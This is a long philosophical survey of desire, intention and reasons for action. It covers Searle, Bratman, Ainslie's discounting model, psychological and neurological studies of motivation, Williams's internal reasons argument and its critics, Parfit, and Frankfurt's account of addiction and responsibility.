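Vogelmann (2021), in *Willing and Wanting*, uses what he calls multiple-incentives cases to argue that a person can want something, and do what would achieve it, without acting on that desire. Suppose Ruth knows that returning a colleague's umbrella would help him and also impress her boss, and she wants to do both. It seems possible for her to return it only to help him. But if desires were forces, both would push her towards returning it, and both would seem to be part of her motive. Vogelmann concludes that people must be able to determine the goals of their actions,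 and he calls this ability the will.

Davidson would say that only one of the two desires caused Ruth's action. This describes the case correctly but doesn't explain why the other desire had no effect, given that she had it and knew that the action would satisfy it. A Humean might say that Ruth was thinking of her colleague and not of her boss. That may be true of many such cases, but Vogelmann needs only one in which Ruth had both in mind.

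Vogelmann's view also faces a difficulty. If Ruth can set her own goals, she should be able to change them. Suppose someone offers her a thousand pounds to return the umbrella purely out of kindness. She can easily return it, but it's doubtful that she could decide to make kindness her only motive, since the money would be her reason for deciding. Vogelmann could answer that Ruth has no suitable reason to change her goal, because the money is a reason to *have* a kind motive but doesn't make kindness more appealing. Even so, the ability to set goals looks much more limited than the ability to choose between two actions.

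Theories of the will also face an old objection from Gilbert Ryle. If an act of will makes our actions voluntary, we can ask whether the act of will is itself voluntary. If it is, it needs an earlier act of will, and so on forever. If it isn't, it can hardly make anything else voluntary. Vogelmann avoids this objection because he treats the will as a capacity for practical reasoning, which ends in an intention, and doesn't use it to explain what makes an action voluntary. Reasoning is something Ruth does, but usually not a further action she performs for a further reason.

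Tamar Schapiro, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues from a Kantian starting point that weak-willed people give up deliberating rather than decide badly. When Ruth has an inclination, an instinctive part of her is already drawn to something, and it is up to her to decide how to respond. If she is weak, she lets the instinctive part act for her. This may fit someone who finishes the biscuits without thinking about it, but it fits Austin less well, because he takes his second helping of ice cream with some skill and while fully aware of his colleagues.

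### Searle's gap

John Searle argues that even a rational person's desires and beliefs do not make her decision inevitable. Tuomela (2002), in a review of Searle's book *Rationality in Action*, describes three points at which Searle finds what he calls "the gap". Suppose Ruth has good reasons to learn Italian. She still has to decide whether to enrol in a class. Once she has decided, she has to go and enrol, and once she has started, she has to keep attending. Searle says that we normally don't experience what came before any of these points as sufficient to cause what comes next. Weakness of will occurs at the second point, between deciding and acting, and he thinks it is very common.

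In *Rationality in Action*, another review of the book, Douglass doubts that anyone could experience the gap. We never experience a cause as *sufficient* for its effect, since we work out sufficiency from a theory. So we have nothing to compare with the supposed experience of insufficiency. Searle may have noticed only the feeling of having to make up one's mind, or some anxiety about it.

Tuomela objects that when an action succeeds, its causes may have been sufficient on that occasion. Suppose a man opens a window to air the room. He wanted fresh air, believed opening the window would provide it, and intended to open it. Nothing interfered, so this combined state was enough to cause the action, even if no law guarantees that people in the same state always act. Tuomela is not defending the Humean view, since he counts the man's intention as part of the cause and agrees with Searle that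 desires and beliefs do not cause the intention.

Even if Searle is right that there is a gap between desire and action, it doesn't follow that the will explains what happens there. Ruth's desires could make it very likely that she will enrol without making it certain, just as smoking makes lung cancer more likely. If she occasionally failed to act on them, that would be due to chance. Searle rejects this and says that a conscious self acts in the gap, but he needs a separate argument for the self, because the gap would also exist if the outcome were partly due to chance.

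Searle also thinks that people create reasons that do not depend on their desires. His main example is promising. If Ruth promises to visit a friend, recognizing the promise can make her want to go. Because the promise grounds her desire, the desire cannot ground her reason to go. Like Nagel, Searle can therefore accept that Ruth wants to go but deny that her desire explains anything fundamental.

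He extends this argument to altruism. If I am in pain, I can say that I need help and that you therefore have a reason to help me. Since words like "pain" and "need" apply to everyone in the same way, I must accept that I have a reason to help you when you are in pain. Tuomela replies that the argument depends very little on language. The important premise is that needs create reasons, and anyone who accepts it can reach the conclusion without talking about words. *Rational action entails rational desire* (2003) also rejects the argument, and holds that a theory of rational action should be built on rational desires.

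Tuomela also notices Searle's claim that recognising a reason as valid guarantees that a person acts on it. This seems too strong and is hard to reconcile with the gap, which was supposed to let Ruth see that she has the best of reasons and still stay at home. Searle would need to explain how a promise can guarantee that Ruth acts when her desires can't.

### Bratman on what intentions settle

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman gives a less mysterious account of what comes between desire and action. He treats an intention as a commitment to a plan. Suppose Ruth would like to spend August in Italy but would also like to spend it at home. She weighs the two desires until she forms an intention to go to Italy, and then she stops weighing them unless something makes her reconsider. She starts thinking about flights and turns down an invitation for mid-August.

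A strong desire doesn't by itself settle what to do. Ruth could want to spend March in Italy more than at home and still not have decided to go. It would then be premature to refuse an invitation at home for that month. Intentions let people coordinate with their future selves and with others. Once Ruth intends to go, other people can rely on her being away. Intentions also save effort, because someone who reopened every question whenever her desires shifted would spend much of her life deliberating.

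Intentions also have to be consistent with each other in a way that desires don't. A person can rationally want to be in Italy in August and also want to be at home then, but can't rationally intend both. Bratman illustrates this with an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. In each game he tries to hit a target with a missile, and he knows that the games are linked so that he can't hit both targets. It makes sense for him to try for each, since this improves his chance of hitting one. But if he intended to hit each target, his intentions would be inconsistent. He can therefore aim at a target, guided by his desire to hit it, without intending to hit it.

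Ties provide another argument that wanting something isn't enough for acting on it. If two routes to work have the same expected utility, Ruth may rationally take either, and her desires don't favour one over the other. She takes one anyway. Bratman can say that she settled the question by forming an intention. A Humean could reply that some trivial difference decided it, such as which street she saw first. But Ruth may also need to choose the night before, so that she can tell a friend where to meet her, and a momentary impulse is then a less plausible explanation of her choice.

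Some philosophers try to reduce intentions to desires and beliefs. On a simple version, intending to go to Italy is wanting to go more than one wants the alternatives, and believing that one will go. Ruth could meet this condition in March without having decided, if she knows from experience that she always ends up in Italy. The Humean can add that Ruth wants to carry out her plans, avoid wasted effort and be reliable. With enough of these desires, the combination might behave very much like an intention. But without evidence that Ruth has them, it is hard to say whether this account reduces intention to desire and belief or describes a new state in old terms.

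Richard Holton uses intentions to give a different account of weakness of will. He thinks people ordinarily use the term to mean giving up too easily on a resolution, an intention formed to withstand inclinations one expects to have later. For example, Ruth knows she will feel lazy on Tuesday, so on Monday she resolves to go running on Tuesday anyway. She isn't weak-willed if she doesn't run because she broke her leg that morning, but she is if she doesn't run because she feels lazy, even if she has meanwhile persuaded herself that resting is best. Davidson would say that if she has persuaded herself of this, she merely changed her mind.

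Alison McIntyre points out that if acting against one's judgement is the only serious fault, people have an incentive to persuade themselves in this way. She thinks it is usually better to break a resolution and admit that one should have kept it than to persuade oneself like this. Keeping a resolution is also not always wise. Holton mentions someone who resolves to go two days without water to see what it feels like. If he drinks, he fails at managing himself, but going without water would be much worse.

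### Whether the strongest desire wins

The Humean reply to all these cases is that people act on whichever desire is strongest at the time. On this view, Ruth's reluctance to climb the stairs was stronger than her desire to stay dry, and Sam wanted wine more than he wanted a clear head. If Ruth keeps her resolution to run, she wanted to keep it more than she wanted to rest.

Thomas Reid saw the weakness of this reply in the eighteenth century. If "the strongest motive" just means the one that prevails, then the claim that the strongest motive always prevails is trivially true. The claim can explain something only if we can find out which desire is strongest without waiting to see what the person does.

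What people do in *other* situations is a more promising measure of a desire's strength than how intense the desire feels or what they think best. The man who gets up to brush his teeth may feel much more strongly about his warm bed, and Sam's case shows that what a person thinks best is no better a guide. If Ruth has often paid a pound to avoid climbing stairs, but wouldn't pay ten pence to avoid getting wet, we can predict that she will leave the umbrella. We can measure a desire's strength on one occasion and use it to explain what happens on another, as we can with an object's weight. Because the prediction can fail, the claim is no longer trivial.

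The main problem with this measure is that desires change in strength, sometimes within minutes. A Humean needs some account of how they change, or else any failed prediction can be explained away. Sinhababu's claim that vivid images strengthen a desire is one such account. The psychologist George Ainslie offers another, which concerns delay. He holds that the value of a reward to a person falls steeply when it is a little way off and more gradually after that. A standard formula for this is

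$$v = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

where $A$ is the value of the reward if it came at once, $D$ is the delay and $k$ measures the person's impatience.

Suppose an evening on the sofa is worth 50 to Ruth, and the benefits of a run are worth 100 but arrive three days later. Let $D$ be in days and $k$ be 1. Ten days beforehand, the sofa is worth $50/11$, or about 4.5, and the run is worth $100/14$, or about 7.1, so she plans to run. When the evening comes, the sofa is worth the full 50 and the run is worth $100/4 = 25$, so she stays in, even though only the time has changed. If she had discounted rewards by a fixed percentage per day, she would have ranked the two options in the same order on both dates.

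This gives the Humean an explanation of weakness of will that predicts roughly when Ruth's preference will reverse, and we can estimate $k$ from her other choices. Ainslie also uses it to explain how people resist temptation. If Ruth sees tonight's choice as a sign of what she will do on later evenings, she is choosing between a series of runs and a series of evenings on the sofa. The later runs are still far enough away to look better to her than the later evenings on the sofa, so a long enough series can lead her to run tonight. Ainslie identifies willpower with this kind of resolve and distinguishes it from suppressing an impulse and from habit.

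Ruth now has a policy that she treats as settled, and to a follower of Bratman this will look very much like an intention. Ainslie and Bratman still disagree about what gives the policy its force. For Ainslie, it is the value of the rewards Ruth expects to lose if she breaks it. If Bratman is right, a plan should affect what she does even when it doesn't change how much she expects to gain.

### Experiments on intention and effort

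In *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, the psychologists Webb and Sheeran (2006) combined 47 experiments to test how much people's behaviour changes when their intentions do. Each experiment randomly assigned some participants to a treatment, such as a persuasive message, that strengthened their intentions. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. Intentions had less effect when people had little control over the behaviour and when the circumstances favoured habits.

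So strengthening an intention does change what people do, but by much less than one might hope. This is awkward for both Humeans and Bratman. The studies measured intentions with questionnaires, and a person who ticks "I intend to exercise more" may be reporting a firm plan or only a wish. Depending on which it is, the results show that settling on a plan, or wanting something more strongly, often doesn't lead to action. The treatments could also have affected behaviour in other ways, so stronger intentions may not explain all of the change.

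In the same year, Gollwitzer and Sheeran reported on more specific plans, in which people decide exactly when and where to act, such as "if I get home from work on Tuesday, I will put on my running shoes". Across 94 tests, making such plans improved people's success in reaching their goals by about 0.65 standard deviations. This seems to favour Bratman, because Ruth can make the plan without wanting to run any more than before. A Humean can say that the plan works by linking her desire to a cue, so that coming home reminds her of it. Both explanations still give an important role to something besides how much she wants to run.

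Experiments on animals separate liking a reward from working for it. John Salamone and colleagues let hungry rats choose between pressing a lever for food pellets, which they prefer, and eating ordinary chow freely available in the cage. The rats usually pressed the lever and ate little chow. When the researchers interfered with dopamine, a chemical that brain cells use to signal to each other, the rats pressed much less and ate more chow. Yet when both foods were free, they still preferred the pellets.

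These rats may have changed how they traded food against effort, rather than wanting the pellets and failing to act. In a related experiment, rats could climb a barrier for a larger amount of food or walk to a smaller amount. With less dopamine, they tended to walk, but they climbed the barrier when there was no food on the easy side. Their desire for food could still move them, but they were less willing to work for a larger amount. Humeans can describe this as a change in the relative strength of two desires, one for food and one for ease. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who distinguishes "liking" from "wanting", would say that the rats still like the pellets as much but want them less.

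The separation between wanting something and acting on it is clearer in patients with brain damage. In *Disconnecting force from money*, Schmidt and colleagues (2008) studied thirteen people with damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select and start movements. People with such damage may do almost nothing on their own initiative but act when prompted. In one task, the patients squeezed a handgrip as hard as the researchers told them to. In another, they could win more money by squeezing harder. The researchers compared them with thirteen people with unmedicated Parkinson's disease.

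The people with Parkinson's disease and the patients with basal ganglia damage could all follow the instructions, and both groups sweated more when more money was at stake, which suggests that the sums mattered to them emotionally. The people with Parkinson's also squeezed harder for larger sums. The patients with basal ganglia damage seemed to show one sign of wanting the money, but they didn't squeeze harder when there was more of it to win.

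Later studies suggest that the separation takes more than one form. *Why Don't You Try Harder?* reports that people with major depression produced more force when something aroused pleasant or unpleasant emotions, but not when they could win more money. Healthy volunteers showed the opposite pattern. The depressed patients felt that they had tried harder for the larger sums even though they hadn't produced more force, which suggests that they were not simply indifferent to the money. Easy tasks may feel harder to people with depression, which would also explain why Stocker's depressed person says she lacks strength.

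*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes a very rare patient who became profoundly apathetic after damage to small areas on both sides of the basal ganglia. In two tests where he made decisions with his eye movements, rewards had unusually little influence on him. Dopamine drugs restored his sensitivity to reward. This is a single case, but it shows that a drug can supply what an apathetic person lacks.

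When a person turns down a reward that requires effort, she may care less about the reward or mind the effort more. Chong, Bonnelle and colleagues (2017), in *Dissociation of reward and effort sensitivity in methcathinone‐induced Parkinsonism*, tested which explanation applied to people whose use of methcathinone had damaged their basal ganglia and a connected area. The participants decided whether various rewards were worth various amounts of effort. They were less sensitive than usual to the rewards, but effort put them off to a normal degree. Their reluctance therefore came from caring less about the rewards rather than from a stronger desire for rest, which a Humean might have suggested first.

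How serious a problem these patients pose for the Humean theory depends on what a desire is. On a pleasure-based theory, Schmidt's patients could want the money and know how to get more of it, yet not try any harder, so a desire and a belief would not be enough to make them act. On an action-based theory, they didn't want the larger sums more than the smaller ones. Sinhababu's account requires a desire both to motivate people and to affect their feelings, and the patients appear to have a state that only affects their feelings. He could deny that this state is a desire, but then the usual emotional signs of wanting something would be less reliable evidence than he needs to show that the characters in his opponents' examples have hidden desires.

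The patients support Kant and Korsgaard less than one might expect. They seem to have lost a mechanism that turns the prospect of a reward into effort, and nothing suggests that they considered the money and declined to make it their reason. A Humean can therefore amend the theory to say that a desire and a belief are enough for action in a person whose motivational system is working. Smith already adds a similar condition, that the agent must combine the two rationally.

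That amendment still has to explain why Schmidt's patients squeezed harder when the researchers told them to. If every action needs a desire, they must have wanted to follow the instructions, and this desire must have affected their grip when the desire for money did not. Perhaps an instruction specifies how hard to squeeze, while someone offered money has to work out how much effort it is worth, and the damage may affect only the ability to work this out. Or perhaps, once someone else has decided what they should do, people can carry out a request without any desire strong enough to explain it.

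## Whether desires give an agent reasons

The patients with basal ganglia damage would have won more money if they had squeezed harder. That seems to be a reason to squeeze harder, even though it didn't move them. According to the Humean theory of reasons, they had this reason only if squeezing harder would have served some desire of theirs, and the desire is the source of the reason. Others think the money was worth having whether or not it served a desire. This dispute is about normative reasons, the considerations that count in favour of an action, so knowing what moved the patients doesn't settle it.

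Much of the Humean theory's appeal comes from everyday cases. If Ruth wants chocolate ice cream and her colleague wants strawberry, they have reasons to buy different things, and only their desires seem to explain the difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Humeans argue that since we already need desires to explain some reasons, a theory on which desires explain every reason would be simpler than one with two sources of reasons.

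### Williams's argument

*Internal and external reasons*, published in 1979 by the philosopher Bernard Williams, presented the argument that most of the later debate responds to. Williams distinguished two ways to understand a claim like "Ruth has a reason to join the choir". On the internal reading, the claim is true only if joining would serve some motive she has, while on the external reading it can be true whatever her motives are. Williams thought external claims are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

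The simplest internal theory is that people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of their desires. Williams thought this was too simple. He imagined a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes petrol for gin. If the man mixes the petrol with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain what he did just as well as if it had been gin, but Williams preferred to say that he only thought he had a reason to drink it. A desire gives no reason if it depends on a false belief, or if the person is wrong about what would satisfy it. Similarly, people can have reasons they don't know about. If there is gin in the cupboard, the man has a reason to open the cupboard even if he doesn't know the gin is there.

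Williams also understood motives and deliberation broadly. A person's motives include her loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and habits of evaluation, and they need not be selfish. Deliberating can mean finding the most convenient way to get something, fitting two aims together by pursuing one before the other, or working out what would make an evening entertaining. Imagining an outcome in detail can also give someone a new desire or make her lose an old one. So Ruth has a reason to join the choir only if sound deliberation from her existing motives could motivate her to join.

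His main example is Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family urge him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and no amount of deliberation from his own motives would lead him to enlist. His family insist that there is a reason for him to enlist anyway. Williams's argument against them goes roughly as follows:

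1. If something is a reason for a person to act, she could act for that reason, and it would then help to explain her action.
2. Only something that motivates a person can explain what she does intentionally.
3. If the family tradition is an external reason, Owen had it even when he had no motive to enlist, so it can't explain his enlisting by itself. He would have to come to believe that it was a reason, and so acquire a new motive.
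4. It isn't enough if his family's rhetoric sweeps him along. If the tradition really is a reason, he must be able to acquire the motive by deliberating correctly.
5. Deliberation starts from existing motives. If one of Owen's motives could lead him to enlist, his reason was internal all along. If none could, he has nothing to deliberate from.

One reply is that every rational person is disposed to do what she believes she has reason to do, so believing that he has a reason to enlist would be enough to motivate Owen. Williams accepted that it might be, but asked what Owen would be believing. If "there is a reason for you to enlist" means that sound deliberation would lead Owen to enlist, the belief is false.

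Williams thought we can still call people who lack good motives cruel, selfish or imprudent, but he regarded the further charge that they are *irrational* as "bluff". He also accepted that someone who needs medicine may have no reason to take it, but only if he has no interest in his health, holds no relevant false belief, and couldn't come to have such an interest by deliberating. Williams thought we are seldom in a position to know all this. When Ruth is recovering from pneumonia and says she doesn't mind the rain, we usually assume that at some level she wants to be well.

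### The premise that opponents reject

Cohon (1986), in *Are External Reasons Impossible?*, objects that "something that motivates" is ambiguous in the second step. If it means whatever inner cause leads a person to act, the step is obviously true but leaves open whether a belief could be that cause. If it means a motive of the kind Owen lacks, such as a desire, a loyalty or a project, the step assumes that external reasons can't explain actions, which is a large part of what Williams was trying to prove.

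Cohon also thinks the second version of the step is probably false. For example, a man might pack a lunch out of habit, as he does every evening, without connecting this to his knowledge that he will eat in a restaurant the next day. He packs the lunch intentionally, but doing so serves none of his aims. A defender of an action-based theory could answer that his habit includes a desire to make lunch, though this desire would add little to the explanation.

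Since making the lunch is not very sensible, the example doesn't show anyone acting on an external reason. Cohon concedes that believers in external reasons still need to find a consideration that would move any well-informed and rational person, whatever she wanted, and to say what mistake someone makes if it doesn't move her. But she thinks Williams can't rule out such a consideration. He said there is no fixed boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion. If so, he can't show that any rational process that gives Owen a new motive must start from an old one.

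John McDowell disagrees with the last two steps. On Sobel's (2001) reading in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, McDowell agrees that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, but denies that she must be able to become motivated by deliberating soundly from her present motives. McDowell's test is whether the consideration would motivate a fully virtuous person. Williams answered that people's faults give them reasons that a virtuous person wouldn't have. For example, someone who can't stop after one drink has a reason to stay out of the pub that a person of perfect self-control doesn't have.

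Derek Parfit makes the more radical objection that reasons don't depend on motivation. In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), he imagines wrongly believing that his hotel is on fire. It may be rational for him to jump into the canal, but he has no reason to. If the canal is frozen, he also has a reason *not* to jump, but it can't move him if he doesn't know about the ice. Parfit holds that facts give us reasons by counting in favour of things, and that we can't explain "counting in favour" in other terms. On this view, whether his family's tradition counts in favour of Owen's enlisting depends on whether enlisting would achieve anything worthwhile, not on his motives.

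All three reject the idea that a reason applies to a person only because of motives she already has. Whether Williams gave a good argument for this idea depends on what "could act for that reason" means in his first step. Sobel points out that radical brain surgery could make almost anyone want to count blades of grass. If that counts as being able to act for a reason, the first step excludes hardly anything. If the person must be able to act for the reason after deliberating soundly from her present motives, the first step is the same as Williams's conclusion. It is hard to find a reading in between, so the argument does more to clarify the Humean position than to support it.

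### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio that is off. The man isn't hoping for music or news, and silence doesn't bother him. His disposition may explain why he turns a radio on, but it doesn't seem to make doing so even slightly worthwhile. On an action-based theory of desire, this disposition is enough for him to want the radios on, so he seems to have a desire that gives him no reason to turn them on.

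This is consistent with Williams's view, since he claimed only that a reason requires a motive, not that every motive provides a reason. But it weakens the argument from simplicity. If only some desires give reasons, something else must determine which ones do, and it may be the real source of the reasons.

Hubin's *Desires, Whims and Values* defends the Humean view against cases like this. Some people walking along a cliff feel a sudden whim to step off, but seem to have no reason to. Hubin suggests that they have a tiny reason, which their other reasons outweigh so heavily that we wouldn't expect to notice it. Similarly, passengers in a speeding boat can't tell whether a feeble propeller is pushing against the powerful one driving the boat forward. Mentioning so small a reason would also be misleading, which may be why "she has a reason to jump" sounds false.

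The reply doesn't help if Quinn's man has a free afternoon and can turn on the radio without giving anything up, because he then has no other reasons to outweigh this one. Hubin thinks that harmless whims do give us reasons. Walking home in the rain from a formal occasion, he might suddenly feel like taking off his shoes and stomping through the puddles. If this doesn't interfere with anything else he wants, he sees nothing wrong with saying that he has a reason to do it. This is plausible, but stomping through puddles is also fun. Someone who had the urge to stomp but expected no fun from it and got none would be much more like the man with the radios.

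A Humean could therefore say that Quinn's man doesn't really want the radio on. On Sinhababu's account, if he did, the prospect would please him and hold his attention. A bare disposition to turn it on is at most one part of a desire, and needn't justify anything. But then the pleasure might provide the whole reason, and the desire none of it. Parfit says that when satisfying a desire would give us pleasure, or when leaving it unsatisfied would distract or distress us, those facts are our reasons, and the desire is not. Humeans reply that pleasure matters to us because we want it. This is difficult to test because people who don't want pleasure are rare and peculiar.

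Other accounts build more into desire, in a way that helps the Humean's opponents. On Scanlon's attention-based theory, someone who desires a thing sees considerations that seem to count in its favour. Quinn's man sees nothing in favour of turning on the radio, so he has no desire to do so in this sense. But if desires reflect what a person already takes to be reasons, they can hardly be the source of all reasons.

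Hubin thinks Humeans have more trouble with desires that people disown, such as an unwilling addict's craving. The craving may be so strong that it's hard to believe other reasons simply outweigh it. He considers a theory on which only a person's *values* give her reasons, but it would leave him with no reason to stomp through puddles, which he doesn't value. He then suggests that people have a reason to satisfy any desire that doesn't conflict with their values. On this view, he has a reason to stomp through puddles, but the addict's craving gives her no reason to satisfy it. The man in Quinn's example still has a reason to turn on radios, unless he objects to being the way he is, so the suggestion solves Quinn's problem only when combined with a richer account of desire.

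### Correcting desires with information

A man who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin may want to drink it, but he wouldn't if he knew what it was. From cases like this, many Humeans conclude that people's reasons depend on what they would want if they knew the relevant facts and thought clearly.

One problem is that being fully rational might change people a great deal. Gary Watson described a squash player so angry after a humiliating defeat that if he crossed the court to shake the winner's hand, he might hit him in the face with his racquet. If he were fully rational, he would be calm and would shake hands. Yet he clearly has a reason to stay where he is. Michael Smith therefore asks what a fully rational version of the player would want his *actual* self to do. The rational version knows about the anger and would want him to keep his distance.

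Sobel, himself a Humean about reasons, thinks that this improvement undermines Williams's first step. His example is a distinctive flavour that people are glad to have tasted once but have no wish to taste again. They would advise Ruth to try it, so she has a reason to. She can't be moved by what the flavour is like because she doesn't know, and the people who do know have no reason to taste it again. So there may be no point at which someone both has this reason and can be moved by it. Sobel concludes that what we have reason to do can depend on our motives even if the reason could never motivate us.

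Hubin doubts that we should correct desires in this way. He imagines a woman who loves the taste of tripe but would never want to eat it again if she vividly pictured where it comes from, out of squeamishness rather than principle. Yet she still seems to have a reason to eat it now. Asking what her idealised self would advise may not help, since that self might be too disgusted to recommend tripe to anyone. Hubin instead counts only basic desires, the ones that don't derive from other desires and beliefs. The man in Williams's example wants gin, and drinking petrol doesn't get him any. This explains why he has no reason to drink the petrol, without our having to ask what he would want if he knew more.

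Lillehammer (2000), in *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons*, raises a problem for the view that whether deliberation is sound depends on how the person wants to deliberate. Someone might want to act only on false beliefs, but nobody could follow that principle, because he would need true beliefs about which of his beliefs were false. If the standards of sound deliberation don't depend on what people want, then people have reasons to deliberate in certain ways regardless of their desires. Since deliberating is something people do, Lillehammer concludes that these are external reasons for action.

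A Humean can resist this last step. Even if an argument is invalid whatever anyone wants, it doesn't follow that Ruth has a reason to spend her afternoon checking it. Sobel likewise thinks desires determine what reasons we have but not what counts as sound deliberation. He accepts that Humeans must then explain why sound deliberation requires knowing the facts but doesn't require caring about morality or one's own future.

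### Not caring about future agony

Critics have long objected that on the Humean theory, a cruel person may have no reason to stop being cruel. Many Humeans accept this. Philippa Foot, for instance, held that an action can be wrong even for someone who has no reason to avoid it. Parfit's best-known objection is about pain rather than cruelty, and a similar implication is harder to accept there.

Imagine a man who will be in agony next month unless he acts today. He knows this and has thought it through, but he has no present desire to avoid the agony. Parfit thinks that the man obviously has a reason to avoid it, and that desire-based theories imply that he doesn't. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, agrees that the man has a reason, but thinks desire-based theories can account for it.

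Parfit thought that having a sensation one dislikes is bad, but that painful sensations are not bad in themselves. He also thought that we have no reason to like or dislike the sensations we do. He insisted that dislikes are not desires, though his view sounds like a concession to the Humean because disliking a sensation is a lot like wanting it to stop. He argued that we can desire things in the future but can only dislike a sensation while we are having it, and that dislikes, unlike desires, can't be fulfilled.

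Sobel replies that this shows at most that dislikes differ from *some* desires, such as the desire not to be in a state one dislikes. They could still be another kind of desire. If so, they would be the kind Humeans have most reason to trust, because we are rarely as well informed about anything else as about how we feel at the moment. Sobel had already argued in *Pain for Objectivists* (2005) that nobody has a plausible alternative to desires as the source of our reasons in matters of taste. If he is right about dislikes, Parfit's own account of pain makes at least some reasons depend on desires.

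The man's agony is a month away, however, so he isn't yet feeling anything he dislikes. Williams might suspect that he cares more than he admits. But if he really doesn't care, and couldn't come to care by deliberating, Williams's theory implies that he has no reason to act.

A Humean could instead say that the dislike he will feel next month gives him a reason today. Sobel thinks Parfit left out theories like this because he defined desire-based theories too narrowly. Such a theory would also give Ruth a reason to learn Italian now because of what she will want when she lives in Italy. It still ties reasons to desires, but it drops Williams's requirement that they be tied to *present* motives. Lillehammer classes reasons that come from a person's desires at other times as external. This may be the best Humean answer to Parfit, but it leaves open which future desires count. If someone knows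 he will become a snob by sixty and want expensive wine, he doesn't obviously have a reason to start saving for it now.

Mark Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), defends a version of the theory that relies on present desires. He suggests that some actions would serve any desire, so everyone has a reason to do them even if people's desires have nothing in common. Applied to Parfit's man, the idea would be that agony would interfere with almost anything he might want to do. If he wants to finish a novel next month, he has a reason to avoid the agony, and he would still have one if he wanted to watch the cricket instead.

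Schroeder hopes to account for moral reasons in this way too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is pessimistic about this, since it seems someone's desires might give him no reason to keep a promise to a person who can't retaliate, or to confess to a crime for which someone else has been convicted. In a 2009 review of Schroeder's book, Sobel also resisted the claim that everyone has *strong* reasons to be moral.

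The agony case raises a similar doubt about the strength of reasons. The man surely has a very strong reason to avoid agony, even if he is only mildly interested in his novel. On most desire-based theories, a reason is only as strong as the desire behind it, so a defender of this reply would have to reject that assumption. The reply also seems to give the wrong explanation, because the main reason to avoid agony is what it is like, and the unfinished novel is only a minor one.

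### Accepting one Humean theory and rejecting the other

A traditional argument for the Humean theory of reasons starts from the Humean theory of motivation. If something is a reason for a person, it must be possible for it to motivate her, and nobody can be motivated without a desire, so every reason requires a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "possible" changes meaning during the argument. Perhaps the family tradition would motivate Owen if he were rational or virtuous. He would then desire to honour it, but it doesn't follow that he desires to now. The conclusion follows only if a reason must be able to motivate people through the desires they actually have, and opponents don't accept that.

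Smith accepts the Humean theory of motivation but rejects the Humean theory of reasons. He thinks all fully rational people would end up with the same desires, whatever they wanted to begin with, so what Ruth has reason to do doesn't depend on what she happens to want. Smith calls this an anti-Humean theory of reasons. Richard Joyce accepts most of it but thinks rational people's desires would still differ depending on what they first wanted, and that their reasons would therefore differ too.

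Even if all rational people wanted the same things, their desires might be a reliable sign of what they have reason to do without being what gives them those reasons. Sobel compares such desires to the groundhog in American folklore, which is said to show on 2 February whether winter will last six more weeks, but not to make it last longer.

Parfit can also accept that people never act without a desire, because he uses "desire" for any state of being motivated. He thinks the most important practical reasons are reasons for *having* the desires we act on, and that desire-based theories can't include such reasons.

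The reverse combination, on which people can act without a desire but have reasons only to do what serves their desires, is less common but equally consistent. Someone could agree with Cohon that the man makes his lunch from habit, without any desire, but say that he has no reason to make it because it won't serve anything he wants. They could even agree with Searle that recognising a promise is enough to move Ruth to visit her friend, and still deny that Ruth has a reason to go unless the visit would serve one of her desires.

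## Desire, motivation and responsibility in people and machines

Tom is addicted to painkillers. He has promised to collect his daughter from school at three, but at two he takes several pills and falls asleep, and she waits for an hour. A Humean would say that Tom took the pills because he wanted the drug and believed they would give it to him. That explanation is equally good whether he hates his craving or enjoys it, and whether or not he could have resisted it. Most people would want to know these things before blaming him. So a full account of what moved Tom doesn't settle whether he is responsible.

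Philosophers also disagree about what responsibility is, and *Precis of My Way* (Fischer, 2010) describes several views. On Peter Strawson's view, a responsible person is a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Others think she is someone we can judge morally, or someone we can fairly ask to explain what she did. Tom's daughter might resent him, judge that he did wrong and demand an explanation all at once. These responses are easier to separate with machines, since people ask for explanations of a program's output without resenting the program.

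### Frankfurt's three addicts

Harry Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Watson (1982) reprinted in *Free Will*, starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Frankfurt calls the desire that actually moves someone her will. If she wants a particular desire to be her will, she has a second-order volition. Wanting to have a desire isn't enough. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug, to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to move him to take it.

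Tom could be any of three kinds of addict:

- An *unwilling* addict wants the drug, also wants to abstain, and wants the desire to abstain to win. When the craving wins anyway, Frankfurt thinks he can truly say that it moved him against his will.
- A *wanton* addict doesn't care which of his desires wins. He may reason cleverly about where to find pills, but he never asks whether he wants this craving to move him. Frankfurt counts animals and very young children as wantons too.
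- A *willing* addict is delighted with his addiction, and would try to revive the craving if it faded.

Frankfurt supposes that the craving is irresistible in all three. The willing addict's will is not free, because the craving would have moved him whether or not he wanted it to. But it also moves him because he wants it to, so Frankfurt thinks he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it. On this view, Tom can be responsible even if he couldn't have done otherwise.

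Gary Watson objected that second-order volitions are only more desires. If Tom has a craving, a wish to abstain, and a wish to be moved by the wish to abstain, it isn't clear why the last should represent what he really wants. He might not care about that one either, and would then be a wanton one level up. Frankfurt had anticipated a regress and said that a person can end it by identifying "decisively" with one desire, after which no question about higher orders remains. Watson thought this either stops the regress arbitrarily or shows that commitment, rather than a higher-order desire, makes a desire the person's own. People can also commit themselves directly to a course of action. Tom would usually ask whether to fetch his daughter, not which desire he would like to be moved by.

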